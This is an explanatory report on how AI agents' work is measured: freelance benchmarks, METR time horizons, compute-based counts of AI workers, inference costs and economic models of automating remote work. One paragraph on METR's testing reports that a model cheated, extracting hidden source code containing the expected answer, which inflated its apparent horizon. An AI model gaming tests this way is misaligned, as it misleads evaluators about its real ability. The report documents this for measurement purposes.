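Tests of AI agents can define success in several ways. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, separates what to inspect (an answer, a file, or the final state of a database) from which qualities to judge and how to judge them. Tests with automatic checks favour work that a program can grade. Developers can also train AI most easily on this work, so agents will probably score higher on these tests than on other work.

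These percentages don't measure the share of all remote work that agents can do. The Remote Labor Index leaves out back-end programming, where agents are strong, because its evaluators view products in a web browser. It also leaves out customer service and tutoring. GDPval covers more of the economy, measured by wages, but in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP and prefer fields where the most expensive models are worth their price, such as chip design and cybersecurity. That makes sense for comparing the newest models. To estimate how much human work AI could take over, a benchmark should instead sample work in proportion to the hours people spend on it, and GDPval comes closer to that.

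### Doing the work every time

A firm needs to know how often an agent will succeed and whether its successes are predictable. Fable 5.2's automation rate of 41.3% is consistent with always finishing the same 99 projects and failing the rest, or with having a 41.3% chance of finishing each project. One attempt at each project can't distinguish these possibilities. In the first case, a firm could hand over whole categories of work, but in the second it would have to check everything the agent did.

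*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on using agents in businesses, treats dependability as something to measure separately from the ability to do a task. One reason is that small failure rates compound when each step relies on the one before. If an agent completes each step with probability *p*, and failures are independent, it completes *n* steps in a row with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, it completes five steps 95% of the time but fifty steps only 61%.

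Signal65, a consultancy, measured this on office workflows. A model that completed 98.6% of single jobs finished about 90% of five-step workflows for an IT professional. This is somewhat worse than the formula gives, because the agent also had to retrieve information. Across five roles, Fable 5.1 failed 7 workflows in 100, half as many as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These jobs are evidently much easier than the freelance projects. But even with a 98.6% success rate, a company that runs 10,000 jobs a month would have about 140 failures to find, without knowing which jobs to check.

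The formula underestimates how often agents succeed when they can notice and fix their own mistakes. An accountant who mistypes a figure usually finds out when the totals don't match, and an agent can catch errors the same way. The formula overestimates success when an early mistake looks fine and everything later depends on it, as with the output limit in Epoch's experiment. So the reliability of a long job depends heavily on whether anything along the way would reveal an error.

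### What the tests leave out

In all the main tests, someone has defined the task before the AI starts. The freelancers on the Remote Labor Index wrote their briefs knowing how the projects had turned out, and the researchers checked that each brief contained enough information and excluded projects that required talking to the client. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on communication between people, a firm's own software, or unwritten knowledge. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude that higher scores on such tests should correspond to greater real usefulness, but that even very high scores wouldn't show that AI can do a whole digital profession, because the tasks are too self-contained.

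This excludes a good part of the furniture maker's accountant's week. When two totals don't match, she emails a colleague, who may not reply or may not want to explain a payment. When the owner asks for "the usual report", she knows that this month he wants to find out whether he can afford the loan. Both tasks are remote knowledge work, but the scores above don't show whether an agent could do them.

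Some newer tests come closer to the conditions of a real job. *Work Agents* lists several that use shared company records and business rules. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) connects professional assignments so that an agent can use what it learned on one in the next. It also describes ClawMark, a test in which the agent works over several simulated days while the files and services it uses change between its turns. However, none of these tests requires an agent to keep a firm's books for a year and then explain them to an auditor.

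## How long a task an AI agent can carry through

Another way to measure agents is by the length of the tasks they can finish. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length means the time a skilled human would need. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its chart of rising horizons is now among the best-known evidence on the speed of AI progress, and people often draw bigger conclusions from it than METR does.

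### How METR measures it

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put together 170 tasks for AI agents, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a certain kind of program, takes a person three seconds. One of the longer ones, making a tool for testing financial trades run thirty times faster, takes a person eight hours.

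METR hired professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, or a researcher's estimate where METR had no successful attempt. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored the attempts, which the researchers counted as passes or failures. Finally, they fitted a logistic curve (an S-shape) to each model's success rate against the logarithm of human time. The formula simplifies to

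*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *p* is the probability of success and *t* is the time a person needs. The fit chooses *h* and β for each model. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any other success rate:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β).

For an 80% success rate, the term in brackets is 1/4. METR's *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 12 hours at 50% success and roughly 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.6. On that curve, the model would complete a four-hour task about two times in three and a forty-hour task about one time in three.

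As with the freelance projects, a 50% success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent always completes the same half of the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results from repeated attempts at the same tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

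### The record so far

| Model | Released or tested | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

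The figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 date from before a correction in March 2026, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, possibly faster at the end. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set to 228 tasks. The long-run doubling time stayed at about seven months, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Part of that speed comes from the choice of tasks, since the doubling times on the old set were 165 and 109 days for the same periods. But the old set also shows the acceleration, and Epoch AI found an acceleration in several other measures of AI ability around when reasoning models appeared in 2024.

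It is less clear whether the fast trend will last. The essay *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base and would soon be unable to keep increasing it so quickly. So far there is little sign of that slowdown. METR says the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. A related time horizon covers questions that a model answers without writing out its reasoning. Researchers using data up to April 2026 expected it to pass 7 minutes by 2028, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* already puts GPT-6 Astra at around 15 to 40 minutes.

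The newest horizons are the hardest to measure. METR's 95% interval for Mythos Preview's horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates the same model's horizon at 87 hours, using other evidence. It also cites Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours, though three tasks are far too few to fit a curve.

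Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, as it normally does at METR, and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Leaving out the affected attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement, and relied instead on other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

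METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated how long the rest would take. METR's analysis of its modelling assumptions suggests that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest listed times are more likely to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's length moves it towards the top of the list. Correcting for this might cut Opus 4.6's time horizon by 25–40%, but the size of the correction is very uncertain.

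A few tasks can also change a model's result greatly. Without the tasks that METR has made public, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the difference comes from a handful of optimisation problems, which the model is generally good at. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop is just noise from having so few tasks.

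### Extrapolating to a month of work

A working month is about 167 hours, so a 16-hour horizon has to double about 3.4 times to reach it. That takes 10 to 14 months at three to four months per doubling. The table's projections start from Mythos Preview in March 2026 for the 50% horizon, and from Opus 4.6 in February 2026 for the 80% horizon.

| Success rate | Starting horizon | Doublings needed | At 3 months each | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
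|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 3.4 | January 2027 | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| 80% | 1 hour 10 minutes | 7.2 | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |

For comparison, Kwa and colleagues' original extrapolation, which used the 50% rate, put the one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

The starting point matters less than the rate of growth in predicting when agents will reach a one-month horizon. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was anywhere from 8.5 to 55 hours, a one-month horizon is between 4.3 and 1.6 doublings away, a difference of about eight months if the horizon doubles every three months. If each doubling took seven months instead of three, the date would be more than a year later. This is METR's main reply to complaints about its wide error bars. In METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Thomas Kwa writes that the slope was always the important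 result, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the last one.

The 80% row assumes that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate. They did in the 2025 paper, where the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter, but for Opus 4.6 it is about ten times shorter. Some readers of *METR Time Horizons* took the widening gap as a sign that recent 50% figures are too high, and METR's analysis partly supports them. The models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and fitting those failures flattens the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon rose to more than 2 hours. Starting from that 80% horizon would make the dates in the 80% row almost one doubling time earlier.

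Chan and colleagues extrapolate the three-month trend further and tentatively conclude that AI could automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. If the 50% horizon doubled every four months from March 2026, it would reach about ten working months by then. If it doubled every three months, it would reach about four years. At an 80% success rate, the forecast would hold only with three-month doublings, which would bring the horizon to between four and five months, compared with a little less than one month for four-month doublings. With seven-month doublings, even the 50% horizon would reach only about six weeks.

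Growth could also speed up. A system that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, so at some point before then the horizon would have to grow faster than any steady doubling. Forecasts such as AI 2027 include this kind of growth. Kwa thinks the argument is good but notes that there is little data on how strong the effect would be. In one such model, changing only this assumption about growth moves the predicted arrival of an AI that can automate coding to anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

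METR's current tasks cannot settle which of these paths AI is on, because none of them takes longer than 30 hours.

### From long tasks to replaced workers

METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, because its human times come from people new to the work, its tasks are mostly software, and most jobs involve working with other people and producing results that no program can score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share METR's chart often imply that AI will soon replace much of the office workforce, a reading METR rejects.

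The measured length of a task depends heavily on who is timed doing it. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix real problems in METR's software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the staff's times would predict. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a 16-hour horizon would correspond to between one and three hours of work by an employee who already knew the job. If the horizon doubled every three to four months, it would take another 7 to 17 months to reach 16 hours of that employee's work.

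But a lot of paid work doesn't need a long horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. Matching the furniture maker's bank statements to its ledger is mostly a series of short tasks like this. A reliable agent with a one-hour horizon and access to the records might manage it. For such work, longer horizons would add little, and the 80% or 99% horizon matters much more than the 50% one.

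Automatic tests also score work differently from the people who have to use it. Whitfill, Wu and colleagues tested this in METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software where automatic tests decide whether an AI's fix works. They asked four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 AI-written fixes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

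The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, the researchers still found that the approval rate for AI fixes was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Some were badly written or broke other code, and others didn't solve the original problem. If half of the passing work on METR's tasks were also unacceptable, an agent working at its 50% horizon would produce acceptable work only about a quarter of the time.

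That discount is probably too harsh for today's agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and it improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human programmer would usually get comments and revise, and Whitfill and colleagues think better prompting could fix many of the faults. They found weak evidence that approval was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant among models that were the best available at release. The study still gives good reason to doubt estimates of replaced labour that treat a passed test as finished work.

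Horizons vary widely between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, with weaker data. It found similar exponential trends, but from different starting levels. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. If horizons in software and computer use both kept doubling every four months, computer use would trail by about two years. The newest agents' high scores on OSWorld 2.1 suggest that this gap has since narrowed.

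The more serious doubt about applying the software trend to an accountant or a lawyer is that agents may improve more slowly at their work, in which case the gap would keep widening. Being worse at it now but improving equally fast would only cause a delay. Epoch AI notes that AI progress sped up in 2024 in programming and mathematics, but may not have done so in work whose results are hard to check. Kwa and colleagues looked for a similar problem by scoring their own tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether conditions change while the agent works. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at about the same rate as on the tidier ones. This suggests the trend holds for messy software work, but a program could grade every task in the set, so the finding may not extend to work that is hard to check.

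The time horizon may not be a useful measure for some work. On SWE-Lancer, a test made up of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price didn't predict whether a model would succeed, even though price should roughly track the hours involved. Kwa doesn't know why. On the Remote Labor Index, success didn't fall as projects got longer. When success doesn't depend on task length, β is close to zero and the formula gives no meaningful horizon.

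It is also unclear what a horizon of several months would mean. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. An agent with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or to do the whole job alone. Kwa points out that METR has no tasks with repeated human interaction, so its data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

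A longer horizon also does not reduce the need for supervision proportionally. Kwa notes that some tasks are only worth automating at success rates of 98% or more, particularly when mistakes are serious or hard to spot. Measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, more than METR has in total. Even if an agent with twice the horizon needed help half as often, its failures would probably be more complicated, and each would take a person longer to sort out.

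## How many AI workers the existing computers could run

Once a company has trained a model that can do an accountant's work, it can run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas each human accountant takes years to train. A rough estimate of the company's computing capacity therefore gives a rough count of the AI workers it could run.

### Counting workers in tokens

The usual method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla. They divided the number of tokens OpenAI could generate in a day by the number an agent needs to do one person's daily work.

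They estimated the daily supply of tokens in two ways, from OpenAI's computing capacity and from its traffic. OpenAI had capacity equal to about 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and used around 44% of it for inference, enough for about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. On the traffic side, about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter as much again for developers who connect their own software to the model, comes to 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

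The number of tokens in a working day is harder to estimate. People think at around 380 words a minute, which is about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. If AI workers used tokens at that rate, OpenAI could run 80 million of them. But GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a METR task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a working day would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could run between 2.4 and 24 million workers. The overall median estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

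Chan and colleagues use a simpler version to count AI researchers:

10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷, or 20 million researchers.

They allow for the number of tokens per researcher-day to be ten times higher or lower, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million AI workers. The figure of 500,000 tokens is the average that models wrote in runs of up to eight hours on a set of AI research tasks. This is a weak basis, because a model doesn't necessarily get as much done in eight hours as a researcher does.

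Other methods give lower counts. Milkweed estimated in *Compute as People* that one H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, on tasks that models can already do. If OpenAI's inference chips ran around the clock at that rate, they would do the work of nearly 3 million people. An older approach divides the available computing power by the estimated computing power of a human brain, which gives only about 100,000 workers. The brain figure is very uncertain, and it shows less about today's models than a count of the tokens they use does.

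About 160 million people work in the United States, and Dingel and Neiman put the share of jobs that people can do from home at 37%, which comes to about 60 million jobs. Chan and colleagues' central figure for the capacity of one company is 20 million AI workers, a third of that number, and their range runs from a thirtieth of it to more than three times as many. Because AI workers don't take weekends off, 20 million of them would do as many days' work as 28 million people with a five-day week.

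### What has to be true for the count to hold

Chan and colleagues' figure holds only if expert-level agents need no more computing power than today's models. If expert work requires a model ten times larger, the same chips could run only about a tenth as many workers. Epoch's figure covers only tasks that AI can already do, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI could fill 7 million jobs.

The company would also have to give all its inference capacity to this work. Much of that capacity is already in use, and giving all of it to AI accountants would leave none for ChatGPT's users. Some chips also have to sit idle at quiet times so that there are enough at busy times. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) allows for this by assuming that cloud services use half their capacity. It estimates that the whole world could run only 6.8 million AI workers in early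 2026, partly because it assumes that each one writes 57.6 million tokens a month. That is 100 tokens a second throughout office hours, about six times the daily amount that Chan and colleagues allow.

Agents may also run less efficiently when they have a long history of files and messages to keep track of. The chip's memory then often limits the model's speed, and much of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused.

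The most doubtful assumption is that agents won't need many attempts or much longer reasoning. The best results often come from agents that use both, such as the team of 1,000 that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. If each researcher-day took 50 million tokens, 100 times more than assumed, Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million workers would fall to 200,000, with a range of 20,000 to 2 million.

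That is far too few to replace the people in 60 million jobs. But Epoch puts the total staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, so 200,000 expert AI researchers would outnumber them twenty to one, though the AI researchers would also need compute for their experiments. A shortage of chips could therefore limit automation in the wider economy long before it leaves AI companies short of AI researchers.

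### What an AI working day costs

*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives representative prices for three classes of model. The table adds Claude Fable 5.2 and counts only the tokens the agent writes.

| Model | Price per million tokens written | Day of 500,000 tokens | Day of 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $20 | $2,000 |
| Typical leading model | $30 | $15 | $1,500 |
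| Mid-range model | $12 | $6 | $600 |
| Small model | $1.20 | $0.60 | $60 |

The professionals in GDPval cost $361 for a seven-hour task, or about $410 for a full day. Fable 5.2 would cost that much if it wrote around 10 million tokens a day. The tokens an agent reads also cost money. If Fable 5.2 read ten tokens for each one it wrote, a day with $20 of written tokens would cost $60 in total at list price.

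These prices are falling fast for any fixed level of ability. In March 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match earlier leading models' scores on six benchmarks. That price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 a small model called Phi 4 beat that score at 12 cents per million. The steepest falls were all recent, and the researchers doubted that they would last.

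Cottier and colleagues compared prices per token, which can mislead because newer models often write far more tokens per answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, instead measured the cost of running a whole benchmark. The cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They used openly available models to limit the effect of competition, divided out cheaper hardware, and attributed the remaining fall of about 3-fold a year to better algorithms. On the science questions, the fall ranged from 1.7-fold for the weakest group of models to 31-fold for the strongest. On SWE-bench Verified, the closest of their tests to an agent's work, they had too little data to be sure that the cost had fallen at all.

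Newer figures are similar. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI put the fall in cost at 13-fold a year. Some of the fall comes from models needing fewer tokens. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), which summarises Epoch's data, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 got the same score with 5 million in December. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) estimates that matching a flagship model from 2 to 12 months ago now costs about 20% of the flagship token price. That slightly understates the cost, because its main example, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored below the flagship of eleven weeks earlier on 14 of 23 benchmarks.

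### Why the newest agents don't get cheaper

Customers who always use the newest model don't see these savings. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark, regardless of score, had stayed flat or risen because better models were larger and reasoned for longer. On the Remote Labor Index, the budget per project rose from $30 in 2025 to as much as $150 in 2026. Agents add to the cost because one task can turn into dozens of model calls as the agent searches, uses tools and checks its work, according to O'Reilly's *This Week in AI*.

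In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that METR's chart of time horizons leaves out the cost of the work. If each new model handles longer tasks only at a higher cost per hour of human work, models may be able to do long tasks years before anyone can afford to use them that way. Ord has also argued that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to use longer outputs, so customers pay for the gain every time they run the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given ability soon falls, and that Ord's argument rests on little data.

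The evidence for rising hourly costs is weak so far. The ratio of AI cost to human cost at each leading model's 50% horizon doesn't appear to have risen, and horizons still double about every three months even when the AI's budget is limited to 1/32 of what a person would cost. The dispute matters less to the furniture maker than to an AI company, because matching bank statements stays equally hard from year to year, while frontier research keeps moving on to harder problems. Once a model can match the statements, the price of that work should drop quickly.

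### When an agent is cheaper than a person

Checking and failed attempts usually matter more than the price of tokens. Rearranging the cost formula from Patwardhan and colleagues, in which an expert redoes any work that fails review, shows that the agent saves money when

model cost + review cost < *w* × human cost,

where *w* is the share of attempts that succeed. The same condition applies if the firm keeps rerunning the agent until a result passes, provided that each attempt has the same chance. That proviso often fails, since GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours.

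In GDPval, reviewing an agent's work costs $86 per task, and having a human do the task costs $361. At those costs, an agent whose tokens cost almost nothing has to succeed 24% of the time to break even. If the tokens cost $20 per task, it needs to succeed 29% of the time, and at $100 it needs 52%. Above $275, it can't break even at any success rate. Cheaper tokens therefore make little difference to ordinary office tasks, where a tenfold price cut from $20 lowers the required success rate only from 29% to 24%. They matter much more for an agent that spends $2,000 per task, which could break even at a 79% success rate after one tenfold cut and at 29% after a second.

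By the same test, Fable 5.2 could save clients money on freelance projects. It succeeds on 41.3% of them, and the average project costs $633 when a person does it, so a client can spend up to $261 per attempt and still break even. If the agent used its full $150 budget, $111 would be left for checking, enough for about two hours of a professional's time. This estimate is optimistic if the agent succeeds mostly on the cheaper projects.

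Longer tasks are harder to make pay. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, assumes that an agent's chance of success halves with every additional stretch of human working time *h*. The expected cost of a success then grows exponentially with the length of the task, while the human cost grows in proportion to it. Ignoring the cost of checking, the agent is cheaper only for tasks shorter than

*h* × log₂(human hourly cost ÷ agent hourly cost).

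If the agent costs a tenth as much per hour, the limit is 3.3 times *h*. Cutting its price by another factor of ten only doubles the limit, and so does doubling *h*. Stakenborg concludes that lower prices alone can't greatly extend the range of tasks worth automating.

METR's measurements suggest that Stakenborg's assumption is too pessimistic. It gives Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour horizon, a one-in-ten chance of completing a forty-hour task, but METR's fitted curve gives it about one in three. On that curve, an agent that costs a tenth as much as a human would be worth using on tasks up to 39 times as long as its horizon. The real limit is probably well below that, because nobody has tested agents on tasks that long and checking hundreds of hours of failed work would be expensive.

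### How fast the supply is growing

The total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown a little more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as Epoch AI reported in October 2026. The leading developers have grown faster than the industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

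Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Its index of capacity accounts for chips' memory and the connections between them as well as their computing power.

The counts from October 2025 are therefore already out of date. If OpenAI's inference capacity has grown fourfold since then, Epoch's median rises from 7 million workers to 28 million, assuming that newer models cost no more per token to run. Chip capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year and algorithms are becoming 3 times more efficient each year, so the share of the world's capacity needed for the same work falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, about two years of growth would offset a 100-fold increase in the tokens each agent uses. In October 2026, Jason Li and Lynette Bye of Epoch wrote that the current build-out could support more AI agents than the United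 States has workers.

More chips won't necessarily make AI workers cheap to hire. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. If firms wanted 60 million AI workers and the chips could run only 20 million, AI companies could charge far more than the running cost, perhaps close to a human wage for work that agents do as well as people.

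## Economic scenarios in which AI replaces most labour

For years, there may be too few AI workers to replace most office staff, but economists have modelled what would happen if AI workers outnumbered people many times over. Acemoglu's small estimate doesn't cover this scenario, because it is based on AI making modest savings on a few tasks. The results of the models that do cover it depend mainly on how well machine work can substitute for human work, and on whether any work remains that only people can do.

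### How well one kind of work makes up for another

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how readily firms switch between two inputs. If remote work becomes 1% cheaper relative to in-person work, firms use about σ% more of it relative to in-person work. The share of their spending that goes to remote work then falls if σ is below 1 and rises if σ is above 1.

Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, by Matthew Barnett, gives a historical example of each. Machines made farming far more productive, and it shrank to 1–2% of US output. Powered looms made textiles far cheaper, and the industry became a key part of Britain's economy. To find out which path remote work would follow, Barnett uses the standard formula for two inputs, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

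*Y* = *A* [*αR*^ρ + (1 − *α*)*N*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

*Y* is output, *R* is the amount of remote work, *N* is the amount of all other work, and *A* is the general level of technology. If *R* and *N* both start at 1, *α* is remote work's starting share of output.

Suppose that share, *α*, is one third, and that AI expands remote work without limit while everything else stays the same. If σ is below 1, then ρ is negative and the remote term shrinks towards zero, so output approaches a limit of (1/(1 − *α*))^(σ/(1 − σ)) times its original level. This multiple is 1.5 at σ = 0.5 and about 5 at σ = 0.8. If σ is 1 or more, output can grow without limit.

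| Elasticity (σ) | Output with a third more remote work | With 100 times as much | With an unlimited amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.08 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.10 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 4.6 | No limit |
| 10 | 1.11 | 31 | No limit |

The first column shows roughly what would happen if 20 million AI workers joined the people in about 60 million remote jobs. The elasticity hardly matters in that case, but it matters a great deal when AI workers outnumber people many times over, which is the case economists and AI researchers disagree about.

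### Weak links

If bookkeeping, design and customer emails became free and instant, the furniture maker could still sell only as many tables as its carpenters could make, plus whatever it gained from better planning and simpler designs. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this reasoning to the whole US economy. They call the slowest tasks "weak links" because the scarcest of them limits total output.

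If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, AI that did a third of the economy's work with infinite productivity would raise output by less than a fifth. Software accounts for about 2% of output, so doing all software tasks with infinite productivity would add less than 2%.

Jones and Tonetti's evidence for a low σ comes partly from studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. One review of those studies found an average elasticity of 0.3, and newer estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that σ, the elasticity between tasks, must be lower still, because the measured figures include firms' freedom to hand more tasks to machines. They also note that the share of US income going to owners of computing equipment fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. This decline is what we would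 expect if σ is below 1, although the data end before the AI spending of 2025 and 2026.

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti built a model in which machines gradually take over tasks both in production and in research. In one version, AI continues the pattern of past automation. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the existing trend. In the other, machines across the whole economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (In practice, something outside the model would stop the acceleration first.)

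So weak links delay an explosion in this model, but they don't prevent one if machines eventually take over every task. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) adds that growth speeds up only once machines have removed the vast majority of the weak links.

Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates rest on weak evidence. They had ChatGPT judge, task by task, how much of each industry machines had taken over in each period. From those judgments, they estimate that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation actually happened half as fast as ChatGPT judged, that lower bound falls to 0.1 points.

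Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of the reasoning but expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes. It therefore expects growth of at least 30% in 2040, compared with the 13% it quotes for the fastest scenario. Growth far above 10% before 2040 would show that even the faster version of the model is too slow. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

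### Automating all remote work

Barnett takes them much less seriously. He used GPT-4o to classify the tasks in O\*NET, and it labelled 34% of them as doable remotely. He then multiplied the supply of remote work by 100 to 1,000 and assumed that half of the displaced remote workers moved to in-person work. With σ at 0.5, US output roughly doubles. This is more than the 50% in the table because the extra in-person workers ease the bottleneck. With σ at 10, output grows more than tenfold, or over 25% a year if it happened within a decade. Barnett thinks the second result is more likely.

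Barnett's main evidence comes from the pandemic. Around a third of US workers switched to remote work in 2020, yet output fell by only 9.2% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that fall could have come from people leaving work altogether. Fitting the formula to these data gives a σ of 12.9, which Barnett himself says should be treated with great caution.

The pandemic seems to show instead that people could do more of their existing tasks from home than anyone had thought, an alternative explanation that Barnett mentions. An accountant who reconciles the books at home is doing the same work as before, so her success doesn't show that ten times as much accounting could make up for a missing carpenter. Barnett replies that a larger share of remote tasks also implies a large gain. That is true, but the gain could be well below tenfold. If 60% of work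 were remote and σ were 0.5, output would rise a little over fourfold on his other assumptions.

He also uses estimates of how well graduates and non-graduates substitute for one another. Most lie between 1 and 3, and correcting for publication bias towards low estimates suggests about 4. This is better evidence, though many graduates, such as surgeons and teachers, work in person. No country has multiplied its graduates a hundredfold either, and the formula assumes that σ stays the same however unequal the mix becomes. A σ below 1 seems the safer assumption for the first years, because firms can't quickly rebuild their factories and clinics around cheap office work. Over decades they can, so a higher σ becomes more plausible.

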